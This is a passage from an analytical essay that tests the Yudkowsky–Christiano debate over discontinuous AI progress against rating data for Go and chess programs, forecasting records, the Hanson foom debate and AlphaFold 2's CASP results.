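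Christiano's first remarks also made the approach to human level look too smooth. He put the 2015 AlphaGo within one or two stones of the best humans. A World Economic Forum article (2017) gives Ke Jie, then the best human player, a rating of about 3,700, which is 2.4 stones above the 2015 version. If programs had improved by 200 points a year from Crazy Stone's level in 2015, they would have reached Ke Jie's rating in about 2024. Even if Crazy Stone's level dates from 2012, they would not have reached his rating until about 2021. Christiano conceded later in the conversation that he had understated this part of the gap.

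### Whether stones were a metric chosen in hindsight

Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in Go by handicap stones. He said Elo was the obvious metric, and somebody who recalculated in stones might have chosen that measure because it made past progress look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. His sense was that going from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years was a "HELL of a leap". He also doubted that programs had been 5 dan in 2012, since they might have earned that rank only under particular conditions, such as fast games.

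Yudkowsky was most surprised by the figure of 8 stones. He would not have been shocked to learn that perfect play could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him 9 handicap stones, so he found it hard to believe that AlphaGo had improved by almost that much. This was partly a misunderstanding. Christiano replied that he meant a fixed Elo difference, not an actual handicap, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Strong players make better use of a free stone than weak players do, so near the top a large Elo difference corresponds to only a few handicap stones.

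Christiano also answered that the graph of Go progress dated from 2014, so nobody could have designed it to make AlphaGo look predictable. The graph is slightly older. It appears in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which MIRI released on 2 August 2013, more than two years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. That report found that progress in six areas of computing tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* reprinted the graph and described Go programs as not yet superhuman but getting close.

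Christiano therefore did not invent the metric, but the evidence for the trend itself is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* names the two sources of Grace's graph as a collaborative Go wiki and David Fotland, author of the program Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the data are poor for the years before programs played on KGS, because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

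A separate record of games between humans and programs suggests that programs improved by well under one stone a year. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes three games at the end of 1997 in which apprentice professionals from Taiwan gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. Handtalk won two. If the apprentices were about 6 dan, as the site assumes, Handtalk was playing at about 6 kyu. By 2015 Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on KGS, a gain of 11 ranks in about 18 years, or 0.6 ranks a year. However, three games are very little evidence for the starting point.

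Go programs had also improved unevenly before AlphaGo. Progress sped up with Monte Carlo tree search, then slowed again before AlphaGo arrived. GnuGo, which used older search methods, ranked 5 kyu. If that was roughly the state of the field in 2006, programs gained 8 or 9 ranks by 2012, or about 1.4 a year, and then only one or two more by 2015.

DeepMind's results also suggest that 230 points is too much for one amateur rank. GnuGo was rated 431 at 5 kyu and Crazy Stone 1,929 at 6 dan, a difference of about 150 points for each of the 10 ranks between them. In the handicap games, four stones, which were worth three free moves under DeepMind's rules, raised the ratings of Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi by between 458 and 597 points, or 150 to 200 points per free move. If a rank is worth fewer points, the old trend was slower in Elo and AlphaGo Zero was further ahead of it.

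The next table shows how many years ahead AlphaGo Zero was under each assumption, counting from Crazy Stone in 2015 and making no corrections.

| Earlier trend | 150 points a rank | 230 points a rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2015, 0.6 ranks a year | 33 | 21 |
| 2006 to 2012, 1.4 ranks a year | 13 | 8 |

Christiano's rate of 200 points a year is close to the rate in the fastest stretch of the earlier record, if each rank is worth 150 points. Counting from 2015 at his rate, AlphaGo Zero was 14 years ahead of the trend, well inside the table's range of 8 to 33 years.

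The corrections reduce all these figures. Hardware explains some of the gap, though probably not much. In DeepMind's tests, going from 8 graphics processors to 176, along with many more ordinary processors, added 250 rating points to the first AlphaGo, which agrees with Christiano's estimate of one stone. Going from 176 to 280 added only 28. This casts doubt on his suggestion that DeepMind could have become superhuman just by adding computing power. AlphaGo Zero also used only 4 of Google's specialised chips during play, while the version that beat Lee used 48. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone. Training took much more computation, with 29 million games and 1,600 simulated continuations for each move.

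Ratings from self-play are a bigger problem. By the formula, a lead of 3,256 points means that Crazy Stone would win about one game in 140 million. Nobody can test this directly, so DeepMind obtained the figure by linking results between programs closer in strength. Many of these opponents were relatives of AlphaGo and played in similar ways. If a new version exploits a weakness in its predecessor, its rating rises even if it has improved less against other opponents. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The ratings of Master and Zero had no similar check, except that Master beat every human it played.

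In *AlphaGo second paper released*, a forum user, pookpooi, informally estimated the programs' KGS ranks as 5 dan for Crazy Stone, 9 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, 11 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, 14 for Master and 15 for Zero. These ranks put Zero 10 stones above Crazy Stone, whereas converting at 230 points a stone gives 14. A gain of 10 stones in two years is 8 years ahead of a trend of one stone a year. Christiano's 10 years is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the earlier record is too uneven to rule out 5 or 20.

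### The same method in chess

On 20 September, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess engines' quality. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope rose a little for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, then levelled off, then jumped for DeepMind's programs. But he had no strong opinion, and couldn't remember anybody saying that the chess trend was breaking upwards. He added that DeepMind had aimed more for generality in chess than for strength. The next day, Christiano posted the ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published since the 1980s. He thought the last point included the first neural network evaluations, but didn't know how large their effect would be after further refinement.

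In the SSDF chess ratings, AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress. The largest up to 2018 came in 2008 and equaled about four years' progress. The ratings can't confirm Yudkowsky's guess about Deep Blue, because they cover programs on ordinary computers and Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine. They also leave out AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, are more direct evidence. In the first match, played in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which is a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. Critics objected that Stockfish was a year-old version and had to play at a fixed one minute per move. In a longer match with more normal time limits, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, a lead of only about 50 points. Stockfish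 had been gaining roughly 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was one or two years ahead.

Stockfish itself adopted a neural network in August 2020. The design, called NNUE, came from computer shogi and uses a small network that an ordinary processor can update very quickly after each move. Stockfish used it to score positions and kept its usual search. In the developers' tests, this made the engine about 90 points stronger, which is again about two years of progress. Neural networks thus produced a jump of one or two years' progress in chess, compared with about ten years' in Go.

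Some of this difference comes from the Elo scale. Top chess engines draw most of their games, and a draw counts as half a win for each side, so even a much better engine can't gain a large Elo lead. The World Economic Forum's article gives a gap of about 600 points between the best chess program and Magnus Carlsen, and about 1,500 between AlphaGo Zero and Ke Jie. Draws probably explain part of that contrast too. But chess progress before AlphaZero was measured on the same scale, so draws are unlikely to hide a jump equal to ten years of progress.

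Neural networks also had more to add in Go than in chess. Chess programmers already had good hand-written formulas for scoring positions and had spent decades making their search fast. Go programmers had no such formula, so the value network supplied a missing part. Go also suits the kind of network DeepMind used. As *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains, the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board, depend on connections between neighbouring points, and don't change when the board is rotated or reflected. These technical reasons are an alternative to Christiano's explanation that few people had been working on Go, and the comparison with chess alone can't show which explanation is right.

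### How long the lead lasted

Other groups were already adding neural networks to Go programs before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an experimental version of Zen briefly ranked 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because of neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3, which only one or two people there were working on, reached a solid 5 dan, 2 or 3 ranks higher than a few months earlier. Go programs would therefore probably have risen above their old trend without DeepMind, though more slowly.

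By October 2017, pookpooi put DeepZen and Tencent's Fine Art within about a stone of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Lee, so commercial rivals took about 19 months to catch up with it. Open programs followed. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in late 2017 as a public reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, using computing power from volunteers. In 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which was trained on about 2,000 graphics processors and won all its games against top professionals. David Wu's KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo in 2019 after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, which Wu estimated was a fiftyfold reduction in computation.

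We can't say exactly when one of these programs overtook AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind never let outsiders play it. But anybody could download a superhuman Go program within about two years of the match with Lee, a much shorter lag than the 5 years that Christiano granted DeepMind over its nearest competitors. The two figures measure different things, though. Christiano's compares DeepMind with what others would have done at the old rate, while the actual lag reflects what they learned from DeepMind's papers. Those papers explained how DeepMind had made the jump, so rivals didn't need years of progress at the old rate to catch up.

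### How strong players lose to weak ones

Elo gives each player a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Go programs break this rule badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by drawing it into building a large ring of stones and surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

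A score of 97% implies a lead of about 600 Elo points, which would make the attacking program by far the best in the world. Yet human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play, could easily beat the attacking program, so no three ratings can fit all these results. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer. The attack also worked, less reliably, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so it doesn't just exploit a bug in one program.

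A Go rating reflects a player's average performance against the opponents in the pool, and nobody in AlphaGo's pool was training specifically to defeat it. The jump over earlier programs is still real, because Crazy Stone and the professionals who lost to AlphaGo were trying to win by ordinary good play. But a program rated 3,000 points higher doesn't necessarily understand every position better than the players below it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in their match but lost the fourth game, in which it made a series of obvious mistakes after one unexpected move by Lee.

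## Who was surprised by AlphaGo, and what surprise shows

AlphaGo's final version was roughly ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs' ratings, but this alone doesn't prove Yudkowsky's claim that gradualists were "caught flatfooted". To judge that, we need to know what they and others had expected. Someone who has never looked at the ratings may be astonished by a result that lies exactly on the trend. Someone who knows about a promising new method may correctly expect the trend to break.

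### Forecasts from 2014 to March 2016

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year. If this continued, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie by three games to none. Bostrom's date was seven or eight years too late, but he had made his estimate conditional on much the same trend that Christiano used in 2021. His error reflects the same break in trend that the ratings show, so it adds little to the evidence from them.

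DeepMind's 2016 paper described beating a professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". In a discussion with colleagues on 21 September 2021, Christiano said that DeepMind's marketers could always find an expert who had made a really bad forecast, and that this shouldn't affect Yudkowsky's view so much.

Christiano thought that a paper from December 2014 had made AlphaGo easy to foresee. In it, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, who all later worked on AlphaGo, trained a neural network on human games to predict the next move, and it was right 55% of the time. Without looking ahead, the network beat GnuGo in 97% of games and roughly matched a program that used tree search, though it usually lost to a stronger setting of Pachi. A reader could guess that such a network would play much better if combined with search.

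DeepMind's later tests suggest roughly how much of AlphaGo's improvement that guess would have predicted. With a policy network and rollouts but no value network, AlphaGo had about half of its full lead over Crazy Stone, though its policy network was a little better than the one from 2014. A well-informed reader could therefore have expected a substantial jump by early 2015, but the paper gave much less reason to expect the value network or the 2,000 points that DeepMind gained between October 2015 and October 2017. Christiano also made this argument in 2021, when he knew the outcome.

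DeepMind announced its victory over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016, more than three months after the games. The forecasting site Metaculus, where anybody can enter a probability, had a question about Go that covered only 2016. A commenter on the logs said its forecast rose from roughly 20% to 90% after the announcement. That is a big change, but 20% for a single year is not especially sceptical. At 20% every year, success would be more likely than not after about three years, much sooner than Bostrom's decade.

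The forecasts for the match against Lee were less dramatic. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and Metaculus gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for weeks.

The published evidence alone would have justified a lower figure. The Elo formula gives the version that beat Fan Hui an expected score of about 4% against Ke Jie. Lee was somewhat weaker than Ke, but still a strong favourite over that version. Forecasters who favoured AlphaGo were in effect assuming that DeepMind had improved it a lot since October. They were right, because it had gained about 600 Elo points in five months.

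### The disputed 20%

Yudkowsky remembered the forecasts differently. In the September 2021 conversation with Christiano and Cotra, he said that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. He cited this as a case where superforecasters had failed. He had not disagreed with them at the time, and said that he had bet with them and then "updated afterwards".

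After MIRI published the log on 25 November 2021, a reader looked up the figures from the two forecasting sites and said Yudkowsky's statement was false. The reader added that much of Yudkowsky's argument seemed to depend on AlphaGo being surprising. If the superforecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, the reader said, people should trust superforecasting a little more and Yudkowsky a little less.

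Yudkowsky replied that his memory was not great in general, but that he would be surprised if it were that bad here, because he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same. He added that neither site is restricted to superforecasters, and that he remembered superforecasters in particular giving figures around 20%. He linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open as an example, but warned that his memory of having read it might be false. The reader accepted the distinction and noted that a fairly large group on Metaculus had chosen 20%, but more than 80% of forecasters there had gone higher.

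The correction therefore holds for the public forecasts. What superforecasters as a group believed is less clear, and one comment can't settle it.

Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky's point held even if he had the date wrong, because forecasters had still changed their minds sharply, but after the Fan Hui announcement rather than the match with Lee. Yudkowsky's reaction at the time fits this account. On 27 January 2016 he wrote on Facebook that neither Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov nor robotic cars were signs that AGI might be close. He then wrote "This is" and quoted DeepMind's abstract, including its claim that the neural networks could play as well as leading tree-search programs without looking ahead. Maddison and his colleagues had reported something close to this 13 months earlier, so at least part of what alarmed Yudkowsky was already public.

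A post from the week of the match shows the value of having a claim in writing. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed AlphaGo's apparent tendency to play games that human experts thought were evenly balanced but that it went on to win. He wrote the post after the second game and published it during the third. After AlphaGo lost the fourth, he added a note that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the post. He said people might not know for several years what truly superhuman play against a top professional looks like.

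### The quarrel with Hanson

Yudkowsky accused people who had accepted Robin Hanson's arguments in 2008 of being caught flat-footed. That year Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky had debated on the blog they then shared whether a single small project could improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but expected the gains to come from many firms. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

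The fullest comparison of that debate with the Go results is Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), written a few days after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had doubted the importance of "architecture", the basic design of an AI, and had expected more to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky had answered that humans seemed to have a better architecture than chimpanzees, and that this mattered a lot. Hanson had replied that the human advantage looked like a one-time gain from being able to build up knowledge through culture.

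In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued mostly from self-improvement, and he hadn't predicted that a program without it would advance as fast as AlphaGo did. In the 2017 essay he says he "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He still counted AlphaGo as evidence for his side, because reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was.

Hanson had answered a similar claim in 2016. He agreed that innovations in a single product can be "lumpy", so that a small, secretive team sometimes makes a large gain. But big lumps are rare and average out across a nation, which is why nations grow more steadily than firms. An AI with human-level ability at nearly every task that matters to an economy would have the scope of a nation. A Go program has the scope of an ordinary software product, so one lumpy advance in Go fit the usual pattern for software. He invited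 his opponents to collect data on many software projects and show that some kind of AI combined large gains with wide scope.

In his reply to the 2017 essay, Hanson argued that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool that outperforms humans, like the many that computer science had already produced, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting a line to data. He expected more such tools to follow, but argued that programmers solve most problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and that the detail of those combinations matters more than any one design. In a comment, he summed up the news as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N+1. He wrote that progress towards human-level AI, averaged over all domains, had been slow, and that at past rates it might take centuries. Later language models are much stronger evidence against this estimate than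 any Go program could be.

### What AlphaGo Zero bears on

AlphaGo Zero counts most clearly against the idea that the slow accumulation of knowledge in each domain prevents sudden gains in AI. Go should have been a good example of this, because players had spent centuries developing standard openings and tactics and teaching them to children. But DeepMind discarded all of that knowledge, and the program became stronger.

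One objection is that Go is a closed system, with exact rules and as many games of self-play as a program's computers allow. Yudkowsky anticipated this and answered that humans had access to the same closed system and still needed centuries. He suggested that his opponents might fall back on a new claim that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn, which AIs could not absorb quickly. In that case, he wrote, they should write the claim down and watch for evidence against it, because the world would end if it were false.

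His answer shows that human culture was a slow way to learn Go, but it doesn't fully resolve the objection. AlphaGo Zero's largest version trained on 29 million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, less than a hundredth as many. The program learned quickly in calendar time because each game took little computation. Faster thinking helps much less when a learner has to grow a crop or run a clinical trial to test an idea, unless the learner also needs far fewer tests.

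Yudkowsky also argued that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not have been able to pull far ahead of the others, because it would depend on components from many other firms. DeepMind did pull ahead, which he attributed to Google's specialised chips, expertise that others lacked, or both. But the lead was brief, since anybody could download a superhuman Go program within about two years of Lee's defeat. The result lies between the two positions, because one firm made the jump largely alone but the rest of the field then absorbed its methods, much as Hanson would expect.

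Yudkowsky noted that in two years Go programs had gone from being no match for professionals to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest. He wrote that such gains could look like FOOM even without self-improvement. The ratings measure this same jump, so it shouldn't count twice. AlphaGo Zero's training did contain a feedback loop between the network and the search, but the loop changed only the network's internal settings. People at DeepMind designed the network and the training method, and the program could not redesign either.

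The evidence on generality is much weaker. One commenter told Hanson that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence, though it had replaced several complicated parts with one simple part and played better as a result. Hanson did not accept that the new tool helped more, or with a wider range of tasks, than earlier tools had. He had a point, since people use older methods such as linear regression in almost every science.

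Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson, wrote that he would change his mind if scientists agreed that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems built up a long record of becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero could be part of such a record, he wrote, but a single case was weak evidence. That seems right. AlphaGo Zero made Yudkowsky's view of architecture more plausible, but the larger test was whether similarly simple designs would later work in less orderly domains.

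In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, the log of a September 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's expectations of separate skills for each domain and smooth progress in tasks like Go "now stand refuted", and he cited GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as well. Elsewhere in the conversations he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity an AI needed to generalise. But he acknowledged that if simple systems improve just by using more computing power, people could build an AI somewhat above human level without any self-improvement. He therefore found it more plausible that the world might spend some time with AIs that were impressive but not yet overwhelming, which partly favours gradualists. The same event can thus support Yudkowsky against Hanson on AI design and weaken part of Yudkowsky's original case for FOOM.

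### Hindsight and track records

Yudkowsky's argument from track record is more about a style of reasoning than any particular forecast. He thought that some of the people astonished by AlphaGo and GPT-3 noticed their mistake but then accepted the next abstract case for smooth progress, such as Christiano's essay. He admitted that Hanson had shown no such astonishment, and suggested that Hanson's ideas might be too abstract to rule out anything so concrete. But if Hanson's theory did not rule out AlphaGo, AlphaGo can't have refuted it, though Yudkowsky could fairly complain that such a theory gives little guidance about what will happen.

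He also warned that, whatever happens, somebody will later be able to find earlier systems that seem to lead up to it, or "draw a straight-line graph, once they know which graph to draw". This is a good reason to be suspicious of claims made after the event that AlphaGo was predictable, including Christiano's, which relies on the 2014 paper. But it is equally easy to pick out jumps in hindsight.

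Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's standard, that a view earns credit only for predictions made in advance, and applied it to Christiano too. He wrote in the comments that it wasn't enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, because Amodei had clearly predicted their success. He also put Christiano in a "more clueful class" than the people who had simply gone along with Hanson.

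The standard is harder for a gradualist to meet than it looks. Christiano complained that all his predictions felt boring to him, because he was mostly predicting that nothing very strange would happen. He could get credit for them only if someone else had given a higher probability to something strange. He imagined five startling events, each of which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and he gave 5%. If none of them happened, he would deserve some credit.

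We can use his numbers to illustrate how much a single surprise should count, though neither man proposed them for AlphaGo. Suppose we give 50% credence to each of two views, one on which each startling event has a 20% chance and one on which it has a 5% chance. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds between the views by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened on the first view divided by its probability on the second. If the event happens, the ratio is 20/5 = 4, and our confidence in the first view rises to 80%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 80/95, or about 0.84, and our confidence falls only to 46%. The table treats the cases as independent.

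| What happens | Likelihood ratio for the 20% view | Confidence in that view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One case named in advance, and the event happens | 4 | 80% |
| Five cases named in advance, and no event happens | 0.42 | 30% |
| Nine cases named in advance, and one event happens | 1.0 | 50% |
| Somebody searches 20 cases afterwards and finds at least one event | 1.5 | 61% |

One surprise can therefore be strong evidence, but eight uneventful cases cancel it. A surprise is also much weaker evidence if someone searched for it afterwards, because at least one startling event in 20 cases is likely on either view. The last row describes Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo better than the first row does, because he chose his examples after the fact and nobody had agreed beforehand to treat Go as a test.

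If Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee and the public gave it 65%, its victory favours the public forecast over his by a ratio of 3.25. This counts against him as a forecaster of Go, but we would also need a probability from Hanson to tell whose view of AI did better. If Yudkowsky was less wrong than Hanson, he deserves some credit, and how much depends on how confidently Hanson expected something else.

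An unplanned exchange on 14 September 2021 came closest to testing Christiano's expectations about Go in advance. Yudkowsky wondered what a measure of progress would show for Go in the AlphaGo years. Christiano said he thought it would be "completely fine" and that he roughly expected the earlier trend in Elo to continue. Because he didn't know the details, he called this more like a prediction than a judgement in hindsight, though he said he shouldn't get too much credit if it proved right. Later that evening he put the jump at "more like a few years". A week later he worked through DeepMind's figures and raised his best guess to ten years. He had clearly underestimated the jump, although he had said beforehand that the forecast should allow for the change from a single programmer to a large team.

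## AlphaFold 2: a jump in accuracy and the question of its value

Biologists and drug companies have uses for accurate protein structures. AlphaFold 2, unlike AlphaGo, can therefore test both steps of the inference Yudkowsky attacked, from technology to ability and from ability to impact.

### How CASP tests predictions

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years, its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just measured or are about to measure. The organisers send research groups only each protein's sequence, the order of the amino acids in its chain. Groups usually have three weeks to return their predicted structures, and automatic servers have 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent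 assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

In CASP14, held in 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods. The organisers divided the proteins into 96 units and sorted them by difficulty into four classes. In the easiest class, scientists know the structure of a close relative, which a program can use as a template. In the hardest, called free modelling, nobody can find a known structure that resembles the target. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a recently solved structure picked at random would usually be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

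The main score, GDT_TS, depends on how far each amino acid in the prediction lies from its measured position. Biologists give these distances in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a typical atom. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* describes the calculation. For each of four cutoffs, a program looks for the way of laying the prediction over the measured structure that brings the most amino acids within the cutoff. The score is the average of the four results:

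GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where Pₙ is the percentage of amino acids within n Å of their measured positions. A prediction with 40% of them within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 70.

The score rises unevenly as the error falls. If every amino acid were 3 Å out of place, the prediction would score 50. Halving the error to 1.5 Å would raise the score to 75, and halving it again would raise it to 100. Reducing the error further would not change the score.

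Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who was developing his own methods, explained what the scores mean in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A random prediction scores about 20. A score of about 50 means the rough shape is right, and a score of about 70 means the overall shape is accurate. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are right too. Moult informally regarded about 90 as competitive with laboratory measurements, which also contain errors.

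### The scores from 1994 to 2020

The table gives the best group's median score in selected rounds. The figures for all targets come from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, and those for free modelling from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

| Round | All targets | Free modelling |
|---|---|---|
| CASP1, 1994 | 47 | |
| CASP5, 2002 | about 60 | |
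| CASP12, 2016 | about 60 | about 40 |
| CASP13, 2018 (AlphaFold) | at least 66 | just under 60 |
| CASP14, 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 92.4 | 87.0 |

The 2018 figure for all targets is an inference from Guinness's statement that AlphaFold raised the winning score by more than 10%.

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* reprints DeepMind's chart of free modelling scores from CASP7 (2006) onwards. The chart gives no numbers for the early rounds, but the bars show no sustained rise before 2018. The organisers' report on CASP7, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, described enormous progress since 1994 but often only modest changes from one round to the next.

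Comparisons between rounds are rough because the targets are different each time. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* adds that targets had tended to become larger, and that assessors may score bigger and more complex pieces as predictions improve. Flat scores before 2018 could therefore hide some progress. The organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets, which AlQuraishi had worried about, do not explain that year's jump.

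The runner-up in 2020 was David Baker's group at the University of Washington. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the group with AlphaFold 2 by TM-score, another measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 on all targets, and Baker's group averaged 0.74. In free modelling, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted only four targets on which any other group had a higher GDT_TS than DeepMind.

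The rest of the field was improving too. DeepMind did not enter an automatic server in CASP14, and the servers from other groups did about as well as the best groups of any kind had done in 2018. So other groups had caught up with the first AlphaFold within two years, but by then DeepMind had moved much further ahead.

### How many years early

The size of the jump in years depends mostly on whether the first AlphaFold belongs to the earlier trend. In free modelling, suppose that the best score was 35 in 2006, which is a guess, then 40 in 2016 and 59 in 2018. If the trend stops in 2016, it rises by half a point a year, and the calculation is:

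(87 − 40) / 0.5 − 4 = 90 years

If the trend includes CASP13, it rises by 2 points a year from 2006 to 2018:

(87 − 59) / 2 − 2 = 12 years

The next table adds a third trend, based only on the gain between 2016 and 2018. It also repeats the calculations for all targets, where the trend starts in 1994 and the 2018 score is 66.

| Earlier trend | Free modelling | All targets |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2016, without CASP13 | 90 years | 51 years |
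| Up to 2018, with CASP13 | 12 years | 31 years |
| 2016 to 2018 only | 1 year | 7 years |

The first row measures the combined effect of DeepMind's two entries. In free modelling, the first AlphaFold accounts for 36 of the 90 years and AlphaFold 2 for the other 54. The 90-year figure is also very sensitive to the best score in 2006. If that score was already 40, the old trend was flat and the jump cannot be expressed as a finite number of years.

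The last row gives the reading that most favours gradualists. DeepMind gained about 19 points in free modelling in 2018 and 28 in 2020, so someone who expected the first gain to repeat would have been off by only about a year. But this trend is based on one gain by one group, and few people would have expected it to continue.

AlQuraishi's forecast offers a way to check for a jump without choosing a trend line. After seeing the first AlphaFold at CASP13, he publicly guessed that the median score would reach 70 to 90 by 2022. Privately, he didn't expect most predictions to pass 90 until the late 2020s, about ten years away. AlphaFold 2 did it in two years, about eight years earlier than he had expected, even though he already knew about its predecessor. He described the same eight-year gap when he compared AlphaFold 2 to having the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012.

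Eight years is close to Christiano's estimate of ten for AlphaGo Zero. It seems more reliable than the 51 or 90 years in the first row, which mainly reflect how slowly the field moved before deep learning.

### What DeepMind changed

Before AlphaFold 2, the best methods for predicting protein structure already used evolutionary evidence. The same protein usually exists in many species, with small differences in its sequence. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. Biologists line up the related sequences and look for these pairs.

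The first AlphaFold summarised this alignment as statistics about pairs of positions. A neural network turned the statistics into predicted distances, and a separate procedure searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 starts with the sequences themselves. It keeps one table with a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain, and a second table with an entry for every pair of positions.

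The network updates both tables with attention, the transformer's core operation, which lets each entry draw on the most relevant other entries. It compares positions within a sequence and sequences at the same position, then uses the results to revise the table of pairs, which influences how it compares positions. It also adjusts the pairs among any three positions in light of one another, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. It repeats these updates through 48 blocks.

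A second part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a rigid object with a position and an orientation, and moves and rotates all of them over several steps. DeepMind trained the whole system end to end, using errors in the final structure to adjust every part. The first AlphaFold's network had learned only to predict distances, and predicted distances may not fit together in three dimensions.

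DeepMind also added recycling. After the network produces a structure, the program feeds that structure and the internal tables back in and runs the same network again, normally three more times. The network can therefore use a rough version of the whole shape to correct early mistakes.

Finally, DeepMind used the network's own predictions as training data. Laboratories had measured only about 170,000 protein structures, but the sequences of many millions of proteins were public. DeepMind trained a first version on measured structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and trained a new version on the measured structures and the parts predicted with high confidence. In the second round, DeepMind removed or altered some of the input so that the new version had to learn more than the first already knew.

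Many of these ideas had precedents. AlQuraishi had published an end-to-end model, and John Ingraham's group had developed another at about the same time. Neither could compete with the best methods, because they made little or no use of related sequences. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on networks that work directly with atoms in three-dimensional space. Computing power was not the main obstacle. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports that training used the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks.

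In its July 2021 paper, DeepMind reported that removing one part of the system usually lowered accuracy by only a few points of GDT_TS, and that the largest drop came from removing two parts together. A version with most of the insights would thus have had most of the accuracy, which is evidence against applying Yudkowsky's argument about 19 of 20 insights to AlphaFold 2. The jump came because DeepMind added many improvements between two public tests. Outsiders saw none of the versions in between, but DeepMind may have seen accuracy rise fairly smoothly.

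The removal tests are limited because they start from a finished system whose other parts DeepMind had already chosen to work well together. A laboratory that had tried the same ideas one at a time in 2018 might have gained less from each.

### What each side claimed

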